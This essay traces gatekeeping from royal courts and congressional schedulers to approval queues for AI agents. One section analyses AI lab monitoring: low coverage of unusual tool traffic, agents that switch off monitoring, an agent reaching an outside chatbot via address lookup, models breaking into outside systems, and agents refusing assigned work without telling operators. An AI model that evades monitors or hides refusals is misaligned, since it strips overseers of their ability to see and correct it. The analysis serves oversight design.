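Grimaldi (2019), in *The Solitude of Power*, connects the dialogue with those interrogations and reads it partly as self-defence. Schmitt names Stalin and Roosevelt as men with monstrous power but never mentions Hitler. Near the start he tells the young man that he has no power. If power belongs to whoever can reach the ruler, a professor who couldn't reach him has less to answer for. This is a good reason to distrust the dialogue about who was responsible for a dictatorship, a question it treats very lightly. Schmitt's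 motive doesn't refute his claims about advisers, which readers can check against rulers in whom he had no personal stake. Grimaldi still considers the account of the antechamber acute and precise.

Grimaldi mainly objects that Schmitt thinks of all power as domination, a rigid relationship of command and subordination, whereas Grimaldi treats domination as only one form of power. Any political organisation will have a top, a middle layer and a people, but the middle layer needn't be an elite that fights over the ruler and loses touch with everyone below. If that is right, an antechamber is unavoidable, but its worst features depend on how the three groups are related.

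*In the Antechamber of Power* (2023) argues that writers from Schiller through Franz Kafka and Walter Benjamin to Schmitt turned the antechamber into the place where sovereignty divides itself among counsellors, bureaucrats and clerks. The sixteenth-century jurist Jean Bodin had held that sovereign power is indivisible, but on the article's reading the ruler's power was always divided, so gatekeepers don't take a share of something that was once whole.

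### Rooms, ceremonies and rival officers

The layout of a royal palace showed how close each person could get to the king. *Long, Dangerous and Expensive Journeys*, an article about the grooms who attended Charles II in exile, describes the hierarchy of guard chambers, presence chambers, privy chambers, withdrawing rooms and closets at Whitehall, the main palace of the English kings. Visitors passed through such rooms in order, and fewer people could enter each one than the one before. This made it simple to keep people out, because the man at each door needed to know only who could pass it. A visitor could also be let in part of the way, to a room where he could see the king at a distance but not to one where he could speak to him.

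Charles kept to this plan even when he had no palace. Keay (2004), in *The ceremonies of Charles II's court*, found that during his exile in the Spanish Netherlands in the late 1650s he was so short of money that he asked his sister to pawn her jewellery. Yet his rented town house in Brussels had rooms designated as a presence chamber, a privy chamber and a bedchamber. The Duke of Newcastle, writing advice for him around this time, asked what made a king more than a subject except ceremony and order. Keay argues, against the usual picture of an informal and licentious court, that Charles took ceremony seriously and used it in politics. Ceremony also helps a gatekeeper, who can refuse a visitor by citing a rule that applies to everyone of the same rank, without giving a reason of his own.

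European courts also divided the work of managing access. *The Court as a Meeting Point* (Duindam, 2018) describes three staffs, for the chamber, the table and the stables, each under a high-ranking noble. The chamberlain managed the king's private rooms, the steward managed the halls where the court ate and received guests, and the marshal managed the king's travels. Each guarded his territory against the others, and the chamberlain and the marshal resisted the steward's claims to be their superior. A petitioner whom the chamberlain had refused might therefore still reach the king while he was out riding.

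Historians once saw these household posts as decorative. The sociologist Norbert Elias argued that Louis XIV tamed his nobles at court by keeping them busy with etiquette and cut off from real power. Duindam points out that noble servants often held political office too, and that even lowly domestics used their closeness to the king to get benefits for their friends. He also objects that a king needed unusual skill to play courtiers off against one another as Elias described. Hereditary succession often produced kings without that skill, and even formidable rulers were vulnerable when they were very young or very old.

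### The Earl of Arlington

As secretary of state to Charles II from 1662, Henry Bennet, Earl of Arlington, controlled most written approaches to the king. According to *Lists of Appointments*, a register of English court officers, he became lord chamberlain in September 1674. The new post involved less work and made him responsible for regulating who could approach the king in person.

A handbook quoted in *Lists of Appointments* gives the lord chamberlain command of all the king's servants above stairs except those of the Bedchamber. The groom of the stole ran that department. He could attend the king at any time, and he controlled access to the bedchamber and the closet, the king's private study, even when he was away. He carried a key that was said to open every door in every royal palace. Under him, the gentlemen of the bedchamber took week-long turns helping the king dress, waiting on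 him when he ate in private and guarding the door. This rota made it hard for any one gentleman to gain a monopoly on access to the king.

The groom's pay suggests how much these inner rooms were worth. Sir John Granville, who held the post for almost the whole reign, received £6,000 a year, half of it in place of the silver plate and livery due to him. The lord chamberlain received £1,200, plus plate and livery worth £466. But Charles may have been rewarding Granville for carrying letters in the negotiations that led to the king's return to the throne, since Granville's successor received only £2,200.

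Arlington had known Charles I's wartime court at Oxford and Philip IV's court in Madrid, and came to believe that high rank brought access to the king. Charles II considered access his to give or withhold as he liked. The difference seldom mattered until Arlington, who regulated other people's access, found that he could not enter the king's bedchamber. He petitioned for redress, and the Privy Council, the king's formal body of advisers, investigated. Arlington's office allowed him to refuse people on the king's behalf, but it gave him no control over whose company the king chose.

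Charles could also bypass his own officers. William Chiffinch, a servant who looked after Charles's private rooms, brought visitors up the back stairs, so they avoided the chambers where the lord chamberlain's staff would have seen them.

The general rules on access changed with Charles II's politics. In a book that Stater (2005) reviewed, the historian Brian Weiser places monarchies on a scale from open, like that of St Louis, who heard his subjects under an oak, to closed, like Louis XIV's. He traces Charles's movement along this scale through palace architecture and the household ordinances, which set out who could enter the king's presence. In the early 1660s Charles tried to be "everybody's king". He grew more exclusive in the 1670s, and in 1681, after politicians had tried to bar his Catholic brother James from the succession, he closed the court to his opponents. After that, merchants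 who wanted a polite hearing had to take James's side.

Stater agrees that 1681 was a turning point but thinks Weiser attributes too much to access. Weiser presents Charles's campaign to take control of town corporations as a way to put communication between the towns and the crown in the control of loyal people. Stater replies that Charles mainly wanted to decide who would sit in the next House of Commons.

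Charles's reign supports only part of Schmitt's argument. He had an antechamber, and people struggled over it. But he grew more isolated because he chose to shut his opponents out, and his gatekeepers often carried out his wishes. An ill or inattentive king would have had more trouble shutting out Arlington, who held high office and had the law of precedence on his side.

### An experiment with congressional schedulers

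The history of royal courts can show how control of access worked, but it gives little evidence of how much a meeting helped a petitioner or how the same petitioner would have fared under other conditions. Modern researchers have tried to measure both.

Kalla and Broockman (2016), in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, studied whether people who give money to political campaigns get better meetings. Comparing donors with non-donors can't settle this, because donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them and might have met them anyway. In the summer of 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaigning group, emailed the schedulers of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, to ask for a meeting about a bill to ban a chemical. All the prospective visitors had donated to campaigns. The researchers sorted the offices into groups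 of three similar ones and randomly chose one in each group to receive an email describing the visitors as "local campaign donors", while the other two received emails calling them "local constituents".

The percentages below are the researchers', and the counts follow from them.

| Who agreed to meet the group | 64 offices told "donors" | 127 offices told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| The member or the chief of staff | 8 (12.5%) | 3 (2.4%) |
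| Any senior official, including those two | 12 (18.8%) | 7 (5.5%) |
| Anyone at all | 33 (51.6%) | 72 (56.7%) |

Describing the visitors as donors didn't make them more likely to get a meeting, but it got them a meeting with someone more important. As at Whitehall, a visitor could be admitted without reaching the decision-maker.

The differences in the first two rows would each arise by chance less than 1% of the time if the word "donors" had no effect. But the main result depends on only about six meetings, because at the rate for constituents, the donors would have met a member or chief of staff in one or two offices instead of eight. The effect on meetings with the members themselves is less certain, since that difference would arise by chance 7% of the time. The experiment covered one group, one party and one bill. Offices may also have taken the mention of donations as a sign that the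 group cared more about the issue.

The experiment gives little evidence of what the meetings achieved. Only nine members added their names to the bill during the study, at the same rate in both groups, and the House never voted on it. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, likewise treats access as valuable to interest groups mainly for the chance to influence later steps, such as the drafting of a bill.

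It also doesn't show how much power schedulers have. Schedulers recommend which meetings to accept. One may favor donors because she knows her employer wants to meet them, in which case he controls access through her. But if she favors donors when he would gladly have met the constituents, the power is her own. The results would look the same in both cases. Researchers could tell them apart by sending some requests to the scheduler and others, chosen at random, directly to the member.

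In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent public records requests to local governments in five US states and found no evidence that donors had greater access. This doesn't contradict Kalla and Broockman's result, because a clerk has a legal duty to answer a records request and uses none of the mayor's time in doing so. It suggests that money matters more where officials are free to choose and what they give out is scarce.

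### What a White House visit is worth

Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, estimated what White House meetings were worth to companies. The Obama administration published most of its visitor records, and they matched the names with executives of 1,500 large and medium-sized American companies. They found 2,401 meetings between 2009 and 2015. In any one year, executives from about 11% of the companies visited, but these companies made up about 40% of the total stock-market value.

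The researchers then calculated abnormal returns, the gains in a company's share price beyond those of the market. From one day before a meeting to ten days after it, the average abnormal return was 0.38%. Companies that had given more to Obama's campaign than to his opponent's gained 0.51%, and the others gained 0.27%. In a 2017 version of the paper, the average visiting company was worth about $36 billion, so a gain of 0.38% comes to roughly $136 million.

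Executives may simply have asked for meetings when they knew good news was coming. Cancelled visits brought no significant gain, but the researchers had only 24 of them, too few to prove much. The 2016 election provides a better test, because the companies didn't choose its date and most people expected Hillary Clinton to win. In the three days after Donald Trump's victory, shares in companies with access to the Obama White House did about 0.70% worse than shares in similar companies without it. Some of that gap may reflect the loss of a friendly government rather than of meetings, though the researchers adjusted for campaign gifts, lobbying and government contracts.

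After their visits, the companies also received more government contracts than similar companies that had not visited. According to the 2017 version, about two-thirds of the increase came from contracts awarded without full and open competition, and the extra contracts explain only an estimated tenth or so of the gain in share price. Brown and Huang leave open whether officials were returning favours or had learned something useful about the companies. A company's share price could rise whether it won a contract because its executive was charming or because he explained the product well, so the study can't show whether access works differently from information.

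It does offer some support for Schmitt's claim that people close to a ruler share his power. The executives saw two of Obama's advisers, Valerie Jarrett and Jeff Zients, slightly more often than they saw the president himself (107 and 103 visits against 100). In the 2017 version, meetings with the president brought an abnormal return of 2.5% over 71 trading days, and meetings with his highest-paid aides brought 2.7%. Investors seem to have valued a meeting with a top aide about as highly as one with the president.

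But an aide may be valuable as a delegate, who makes decisions on the president's behalf, or as a gatekeeper, who can get a visitor or an argument through to him. The visitor records list only the visitor, the official, the time and the place, not the executives who asked for a meeting and didn't get one or the staff who turned them down.

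## Approval queues for AI actions

An approval queue is software that sorts requests for a busy official. Unlike the White House visitor records, it could list everyone it turned away with almost no extra work, and the official could read the rule it uses to sort requests.

At the port, the queue holds leases and payments that AI agents can't complete without a sign-off. Other queues hold reports of what agents have already done. A risk update that Anthropic published in April 2026 puts monitoring after the fact and measures that block an action under separate headings. Someone reviewing reports can't prevent the actions they describe, though she may stop the agent before it does more.

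### The parts of a queue

Somebody has to settle five things before a queue can work, and it is often not the person who will use it.

| Part | What it decides at the port | Who is likely to set it |
|---|---|---|
| Entry rule | Which actions need the director's approval | The administrator or the software's supplier |
| Order | Which request she sees first | The supplier, or an agent that labels its own requests |
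| Time | How long she has for each | The managers who decide how many agents to run |
| Grouping | Whether she answers one at a time or fifty at once | The designer of the screen |
| Default | What happens if she hasn't answered by Friday | The administrator, or whoever accepted the supplier's settings |

The entry rule may be a written policy. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (Raghav, Pandi and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from the company SuperAgentX, expresses the check as Eval(q, Π) = (d, Γ). The request, q, states who wants to do what, to which resource and in what circumstances, and Π is the set of policies. The software returns a decision, d, and a list of obligations, Γ, which can include getting a person's approval. Because the check runs separately from the agent's reasoning, the agent can't argue its way past it. But if the policy sends payments above €50,000 to the finance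 officer, an agent that pays €30,000 twice will not trigger it, unless the policy's writer thought to add payments together.

Other systems use an AI model to judge which actions are risky. Pistillo and colleagues point out that such a model stops only what someone has defined as risky, and that users can change the categories and the exceptions. They note that as Anthropic's agents do more of its research, the company is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions, but has not yet said which ones.

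The order of requests matters most when the queue never empties. Suppose 60 requests arrive each day and the director answers 40. If she takes the oldest first, every request eventually gets an answer, but the wait grows by half a working day every day. If she takes urgent requests first, and 40 a day carry that label, she never reaches the rest, so whoever controls the label decides which requests she never sees.

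A reviewer with 400 requests and six hours has 54 seconds for each. If 20 of them need ten minutes, the other 380 get about 25 seconds each, and she has to know which 20 before she starts.

The wait also grows much faster than the workload as she nears her limit. Under the standard assumptions for a single person answering requests that arrive at random, the average time from arrival to answer is 1 ÷ (c − a), where c is the number she can answer in an hour and a is the number that arrive. If she can answer ten an hour and eight arrive, a request takes half an hour on average. At nine and a half it takes two hours, and at 9.9 it takes ten. Someone can therefore delay a rival's lease by having an agent send her a few more harmless requests. Growth in output alone can have the same effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code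 per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, and anyone who reviews that code faces a similar increase unless the company changes how it reviews.

Grouping requests saves time by making them harder to refuse. Suppose the screen shows 50 requests above a single "approve all" button, and each request has a 2% chance of containing a mistake. The chance that the batch contains at least one mistake is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. If the director rejected every batch with a mistake in it, she would reject nearly two in three and hold up about 48 sound requests each time.

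The default determines what happens to every request the director doesn't answer. Suppose she answers 60 of every 100 requests, approving 54 and refusing 6. If silence counts as refusal, 54 of the 100 go ahead, and if it counts as approval, 94 do. Her judgement is the same in both cases, but the person who chose the default decided the other 40.

### A queue compared with an antechamber

Whoever sets up an approval queue can keep a request waiting, let another go ahead of it or shut it out, as Charles II's lord chamberlain could with visitors. Schmitt would probably have seen the queue as another corridor to the ruler. The comparison is strongest for delay and order, and weaker for who gains from waiting.

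A petitioner whom Charles never saw usually got nothing, so people struggled to reach the front. Where silence counts as approval, however, an AI agent gets what it asked for if nobody reads its request, so a crowded queue helps it.

Petitioners also waited at their own expense, so the king was under no pressure to see them quickly. When an AI agent waits for approval, its owner bears the cost. Pistillo and colleagues quote an Anthropic figure that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for human input. A director whose agents are idle has a strong reason to clear her approval queue, and the fastest way to do that is to approve everything.

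In some ways an approval queue is fairer than a secretary, because a manager can't get a request through faster with charm, a good telephone manner or a favour owed. An auditor can also read the rule that made a request wait nine days, whereas a secretary can always say that the diary was full.

The queue's main weakness is that only items can enter it, not people. Suppose a fishing cooperative has moored at the port's quay for thirty years under an informal arrangement that none of the bids mention. When the agent asks for approval of the lease, the cooperative has no request in the queue and may not know that anyone is making a decision. At Whitehall its members could have sat in a guard chamber until somebody asked what they wanted, or paid a servant to take them up the back stairs. If they had been refused, they would at least have known it, whereas people left out of a queue may not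 learn of the decision until the new tenant's ships arrive.

The port could publish pending leases for a week and let any objection suspend the default. Someone other than the agent's supplier would have to decide which objections count, and that person would become a gatekeeper too. The port would also need a rule against bulk objections, because anyone able to send them could block every lease.

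The objection may come from the agent itself. According to a Benzinga item reposted by Webull, Anthropic disclosed a case in which Claude agents refused parts of an assigned task, and the human operators didn't notice until a manual review three days later. The item is short, thin evidence and doesn't explain the refusal, but it shows that a system can deliver an agent's finished work without telling people that the agent declined to do some of it. If the port's agent refused to draft a clause because it looked unlawful, the director would want that refusal at the top of her list.

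### What people read at Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies that build AI agents have queues for reviewing the agents' actions after the fact, and these are far larger than any port's. Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, collected the companies' published figures. At Anthropic, AI monitors read transcripts of agents' sessions and flag the one or two in every thousand that look harmful, roughly 100,000 a week.

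| Step at Anthropic | Transcripts a week |
|---|---|
| Agents produce (implied by the flagging rate) | 50–100 million |
| AI monitors flag | about 100,000 |
| People read | about 50 |

People therefore read about one flag in 2,000 and one transcript in every one or two million. The ratio is approximate because the 50 comes from Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 and the 100,000 from a separate publication on the pace of its research. The figures also cover only Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

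AI software filters the flagged cases and summarises them repeatedly before people read them, which can lose or distort facts. How useful the human review is depends heavily on these steps. Suppose 500 of the 100,000 flags concern something serious. If the software passed on 50 flags at random each week, people would see one serious case every four weeks on average. If it ranked the flags perfectly, people would read 50 serious cases each week and still miss 450. Anthropic said in the August report that it "did not run extensive evaluations" of the repeated summarising or of the human review, so outsiders cannot tell where its review falls between these extremes.

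A monitor also has to check an action before it can flag it. rud.is (2026), a blog that reviewed the August report, lists the share of each kind of internal traffic that the monitors checked. One monitor, which reads both the instructions an agent received and its response, checked 25% of consequential actions in common programming tools, 0.2% of other traffic that involved tools, and 0.02% of the rest. An older monitor, which reads only what the model wrote, checked all the reasoning that models produce inside common agent software.

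If the software picks actions independently, the fuller monitor has a 94% chance (1 − 0.75¹⁰) of checking at least one of ten consequential actions that an agent takes in a common programming tool. If the agent takes the same ten actions through unusual software, the chance is 2%. The entry rule therefore works well against careless agents that use ordinary tools, but poorly against an agent with a reason to avoid them.

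According to rud.is, the report admits there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, and gives the specifics only in an unredacted version. Pistillo and colleagues add that OpenAI's agents have launched deployments with monitoring switched off. An agent that can do this controls which of its actions enter the approval queue.

OpenAI's March 2026 account of its system implies that its monitors escalated 10 to 100 of every million internal coding agent sessions for human review. The monitors reportedly read a session in full within 30 minutes of its end. OpenAI listed reliability standards for the human reviewers as future work, so at both companies human review is the step with the fewest published tests.

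Reviewers can respond quickly to a single alarm even when the rate of review is low. OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 that an agent had used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Most of the delay came after that, because OpenAI took another two and a half hours to end the run. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 900 actions in that time.

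Bursts of flags are a harder test for reviewers. Pistillo and colleagues imagine an incident that produces 5,000 flags at a company whose staff review 50 a week. Clearing them would take 100 weeks, though they concede that reviewers could speed up in an emergency. Anthropic's software passes 50 flags to people in a normal week, which may be well below the number they could read. Ten reviewers who each read 20 cases a day would finish in five weeks. Flags from one incident also probably resemble one another, so the first 30 may be enough to explain the rest. Still, nobody outside the company knows how many flags its staff could review, and an agent that is still running can add flags faster than anyone can read them.

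### Approval fatigue

Programmers who use AI agents work through a small approval queue all day. Before the agent runs a command or changes a file, a permission request appears, and work stops until the programmer clicks. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 people who work this way and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions on permissions. Respondents could choose more than one description of what they do.

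| How they handle permission requests | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file that the request names | 31.8% |
| Look mainly at the command or title | 25.2% |
| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third of respondents (33.6%) admitted they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of working faster, and another found careful reading exhausting. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and people tend to overrate their own diligence, so the share who read carefully is probably smaller than reported.

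Reviewers sensibly look harder at some requests than others. About three quarters (76.6%) pay more attention to requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% to requests they didn't expect. More than half would never give an agent full administrator rights. But a harmful request that looks routine gets no extra scrutiny. One interviewee described approving an action and then watching the agent do something different from what they had understood it would do.

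Salerno and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that users of Claude Code approve 93% of permission prompts. This figure doesn't prove that users are fatigued, though people often quote it as proof. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. Users who approve 93% refuse 70, which could include all 20 harmful requests or none of them. The approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how closely users pay attention. Measuring attention requires test requests whose right answer the tester already knows.

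An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, comes closer. Yan had 113 people supervise a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond what the agent was supposed to do. The experiment compared approval of each action, automatic review by a model, and rules that the supervisors wrote in advance. The rules blocked less of the overreach than either other method. Most of the overreaching actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them at the time. The participants chose "ask me" for most of their rules, which sent the decisions back to the moment when they were busiest.

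Fatigue can also change which requests enter the queue. A programmer who is tired of a prompt can usually tell the software to stop asking, and software that learns from past answers may stop on its own. Either way, a few careless approvals can keep later requests of that type from reaching a person. Salerno and colleagues therefore advise designers not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference. They also want a way to refuse a whole approach, since an agent that is refused one command may look for another route to the same result.

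Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that an approver has to keep track of the agent's plan, judge each step as an expert would and foresee its effects, while pursuing the goal she wanted the agent's help with. They add that long use of automated systems wears away the skills this requires, and cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who in 1983 called it an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less ready its operator is to step in. If developers then train new models on the approvals of worn-out users, the models learn to treat careless approval as success.

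The position paper takes much of its evidence from other kinds of automation or from early studies, so it is stronger on why oversight should decay than on how fast it does. Its remedies include deliberate pauses at important points, training staff to recognize the signs of fatigue, and rotating staff so that nobody approves requests all day. A pause works only if it is rare. If the port's software made the director wait ten seconds before every approval, 400 requests would use up 67 minutes of her six hours, and she would soon learn to look away while she waited.

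Interrupting programmers less often may help more than making each interruption slower. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82.2% of respondents were more willing to grant permission inside an isolated environment, where a mistake can't spread. That is sensible if the isolation holds, because the programmer can ignore many small requests and focus on those that would affect something outside it. Salerno and colleagues also cite a 48-person study in which participants preferred confirming an agent's work at chosen points during a task to confirming everything at the end.

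### Cigna's batches

People were approving software's proposals in bulk before AI agents arrived. In March 2023 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*, by Patrick Rucker, Maya Miller and David Armstrong. It described software at Cigna, a large American health insurer, that compared the diagnosis on a claim with a list of the tests and treatments Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. If the claimed test or treatment wasn't on the list, the software sent the claim to a company doctor to refuse. Many American states require a doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds.

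Doctors signed these refusals in batches, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That took about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with the 25,000 hours it would have taken to spend five minutes on each claim. A former Cigna doctor told the reporters that 50 refusals took ten seconds.

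Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said the system was simple sorting technology that used no AI, matched codes on common, low-cost procedures and helped it pay doctors faster. It also said that the review took place after treatment, so it did not deny anyone care, and that patients and their doctors could resubmit a claim or appeal.

This reply is partly right. If a claim carries the wrong code, a doctor learns nothing about the code by reading the patient's history, and nobody would want a physician to spend five minutes on a clerical error. But then the doctor's signature adds no medical judgement, and a state that requires such judgement isn't getting it. A refusal after treatment also leaves someone with the bill. Patients could appeal, but an internal Cigna document on one such test estimated that only 5% would.

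Each part of the queue favoured refusal. The software selected which claims entered it, the screen grouped them, and the workload determined how long doctors had for each one. If a patient did nothing, the refusal stood, much as an AI agent's request goes ahead when silence counts as approval. The doctors had formal authority over every claim, but the people who wrote the list of accepted treatments had most of the real authority.

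Unlike the port, Cigna saved money on the refusals its queue produced, so it had little reason to want its doctors to slow down. A company that reviews its own agents' transcripts has a strong interest in finding the dangerous ones, but it also wants to keep the agents working.

### The case for screening by machine

The best defence of all these arrangements is that human attention is scarce, and that without screening people would spend nearly all of it on harmless cases. After Anthropic found that some of its models had reached the internet during tests and broken into other organisations' systems, it scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. At one minute per transcript, people would have needed more than 4,000 working years to review all 481 million, and about 80 to review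 the 9.2 million.

Screening also makes human review more productive. Suppose 100 of a million sessions are dangerous, and a monitor catches 90% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It passes on 90 dangerous sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so about one in 110 flagged sessions is dangerous. A second filter that keeps 90% of the dangerous sessions and drops 99% of the false alarms leaves 81 dangerous and 100 harmless, so nearly half the sessions a person reads are dangerous. If she read 181 sessions at random instead, she would almost certainly find no dangerous ones.

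But 19 of the 100 dangerous sessions never reach her, so she can't catch them however careful she is. Something similar happened at Anthropic. Its earlier search missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to have internet access, and it noticed them only in August 2026, while gathering material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. They contained a fourth incident, from January, which the reviewers had never seen.

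The wider scan found all four known incidents again, which counts in favour of the method, but a screen that caught only 70% of such incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time (0.7⁴).

A company could also have people read a random sample of what the monitors let through. This would expose a badly broken monitor, but it is a weak test for rare dangers. Suppose reviewers read 50 unflagged transcripts a week for a year, 2,600 in all, and find nothing serious. By a common statistical rule of thumb, they can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 2,600 are serious. At 50 million transcripts a week, there could still be nearly 60,000 serious ones each week. The company could test the monitors much faster by planting known errors in the traffic.

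The defence therefore justifies screening but doesn't settle who should control it. Reading 50 well-chosen cases does more good than skimming 5,000, provided that somebody other than the people who run the agents can change the rule that selects cases and look at what it excludes.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that long review times could also push companies to shorten the queue by letting AI agents handle flags themselves, for instance by ending a task or withdrawing an agent's access. That would have saved most of the two and a half hours in OpenAI's case. But people would no longer review those flags, so the researchers ask companies to report separately how many flags AI agents resolve on their own.

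## Cases where the three routes overlap

An AI system that summarises flagged cases, picks the ones a reviewer sees and closes the rest does work that the port split among an analyst, a secretary and a registrar. Human gatekeepers have often combined these jobs too, which makes it hard to tell where their power comes from. The source matters because the port director can't prevent a false lease by reading every bid, or a slanted note by locking up the stamp.

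### Three tests

Each test imagines taking away one thing that a gatekeeper may rely on, and asks whether his power would go with it.

- The knowledge test: would his power vanish if the principal knew everything? If so, he has been filtering.
- The mark test: would it vanish if the principal alone could make the mark? If so, he has custody.
- The open-door test: would it vanish if anyone could walk in? If so, he controls personal access.

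The tests work best as questions about how much power a gatekeeper would keep, because he may lose only part of it. Even if the director knew at once that the registrar had stamped a false lease, she would still have to persuade the bank to stop honouring it.

Some gatekeepers hold power by more than one route. Suppose the director negotiates with a shipowner who speaks only Greek, and her interpreter softens a threat. He is filtering, because he could not do this if she understood Greek. Letting in more visitors wouldn't help her, since she would need the same interpreter for every Greek visitor. But he also speaks for her. If he tells the shipowner that she accepts, the shipowner will take that as her word and order his ships to sail. If agreements bound nobody until she signed them, the interpreter would lose this second power, so he also has a kind of custody, in which his voice serves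 as her signature.

A physician who bans visitors to a port's sick director seems to control access to her. But she would overrule him if she knew she was well enough to see people, so the ban depends on medical knowledge that she lacks. He has a different kind of power if the port's statutes let him certify whether she is fit to make decisions. He would keep that power even if she had all the information, held every stamp and saw anyone who wanted to see her, because the statutes give him formal authority over that one question and make him a principal himself.

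Blank sheets signed in advance show that the mark test needs careful wording. Before a long voyage, the director signs ten empty sheets and leaves them with the registrar. She alone made the signatures, but he can write a lease above any of them. The test should therefore be whether she alone could attach her mark to a text. A digital signature prevents this problem unless she lends someone the signing key. Lending the key would be worse than leaving the sheets, because it can be used more than ten times.

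An oral order carries no mark that anyone can inspect. Suppose a secretary comes out of the director's office and tells the harbour master that the director wants the quay clear by tonight. He obeys because he knows the secretary has just been with her. He could expose a false order by walking in and asking her, and the port could prevent one by obeying only signed orders. The secretary's power passes both the open-door test and the mark test, because people treat closeness to the director as proof of what she wants.

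If the director is in a coma, the knowledge test does not apply, because nobody can inform or mislead her. Whoever has the stamp can still issue leases. Whoever controls the door can no longer influence her decisions but can still hide her condition from outsiders.

| | Filtering | Custody of a mark | Control of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the holder create a decision without the principal? | No | Yes | Only if people accept his word as hers |
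| Can he block one? | Yes, if she never hears of the matter | Yes, while no other mark will do | Yes, if the visitor has no other way to reach her |
| Can he shape one? | Yes | A little, through wording and timing | Yes, by choosing who argues and bargains with her |
| Who is likely to notice? | Hardly anyone | The principal, if she sees the document | The people he turns away |
| Can she undo the result? | If she learns of it before others rely on her choice | Only if outsiders stop honouring the document | If she meets the visitor before she is committed |
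| Does his power survive her absence? | Yes, and it often grows | Yes | Yes, if he controls how people reach her |
| Does it survive her death? | No, though he can slant what her successor hears | Until the news spreads, and marked documents may last longer | Only while he can hide the death |

Someone who controls a principal's signature can act without her, so that control becomes more valuable as she grows weaker. Being close enough to her to obtain it becomes more valuable too.

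### Henry VIII's dry stamp

In 1545 Henry VIII was 54 and often ill, and he had never liked paperwork. That August his officials had a stamp of his signature made. It was called a dry stamp because it pressed an outline into the paper without ink. A clerk then filled it in with a pen.

An act of 1536 had made it high treason to forge the king's signature, so anyone who helped make the stamp was at risk. *Henry VIII* (Gairdner and Brodie, 1907), a printed summary of the state papers, lists a pardon dated 26 August for the king's two principal secretaries, Sir William Paget and Sir William Petre, along with a clerk and a London goldsmith. The pardon recorded that the king had expressly ordered the new stamp.

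Henry gave the stamp to his privy chamber, the staff who attended him in his private rooms, rather than to one of the offices that kept his seals. Sir Anthony Denny, the chamber's leading member, had charge of the stamp with his brother-in-law John Gates, and a clerk named William Clerc applied it.

Clerc kept lists of the papers he stamped. On 21 September 1545, at Windsor, he stamped a hundred, which Gairdner and Brodie also summarise. They include a receipt for £3,000, a place in an almshouse for a soldier who had lost a leg at Boulogne, and wages of fourpence a day for a bagpipe player. Clerc wrote that the king "caused me" to stamp them in Denny's presence, but not that the king was there, so we can't tell from the list whether Henry looked at any of them.

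The lists show some safeguards. More than forty entries name someone who had asked for the favour or an official who had countersigned the paper, so Denny and Clerc would have needed an accomplice to invent those grants. Henry could also check the lists themselves.

But Denny appears among the beneficiaries. One paper gave him a stewardship, another gave one to Gates, and two more concerned payments of £1,000 to Denny, with no countersigner noted. This doesn't prove abuse, since at least one of the £1,000 payments was for the king's use and kings commonly rewarded their attendants. But to check the people who used the stamp, Henry would have needed a record that came from those same people.

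The most important paper they stamped was Henry VIII's will, dated 30 December 1546. He had come down with a fever earlier that month, but the Council told its ambassador in France that he was now "well rid of it", according to a later volume of *Henry VIII* (Gairdner and Brodie, 1910). He died on the night of 27 January 1547. His heir, Edward, was nine, and the will named 16 executors who would also form the boy's council. They included Paget, Denny and Sir William Herbert, another chief gentleman of the privy chamber, according to The Anne Boleyn Files' *Henry VIII's Will*. A man who controlled the stamp therefore gained a share in the government through a document the stamp had made binding.

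One of the two objections that followed was legal. Parliament had allowed Henry to settle the succession in a will signed with his own hand, and a stamp arguably didn't meet that condition. The will passed over the descendants of his elder sister, and in 1567 a negotiator for her granddaughter, Mary, Queen of Scots, raised this objection. If Henry ordered the stamping and watched it, the objection seems weak, since a man who has someone guide his hand has still signed. But the act specifically required the king's own hand as a safeguard, which the stamp removed.

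Parliament did reject the stamp in another case, the attainder of the Duke of Norfolk, an act condemning him for treason. The will and the attainder were the last two entries on Clerc's list for January 1547. Henry's death saved Norfolk from execution, and in 1553 Parliament declared the attainder void, partly because the document giving royal assent had the stamp on it instead of the king's own signature. Henry's daughter Mary I was queen by then, and she had no reason to apply the same argument to the will, which confirmed her own place in the succession.

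The other objection was that somebody had tampered with the will. It was dated 30 December but came next to last on the January list of stamped documents. It may have been stamped when Henry was dying or dead, or the clerk may have been behind with his list. Suspicion grew because of what historians call the "unwritten will", gifts that Henry had supposedly promised his inner circle before he died. The evidence for it was testimony to the Privy Council from Paget, Denny and Herbert. Paget told the events in order but gave no dates, which left room for rival theories.

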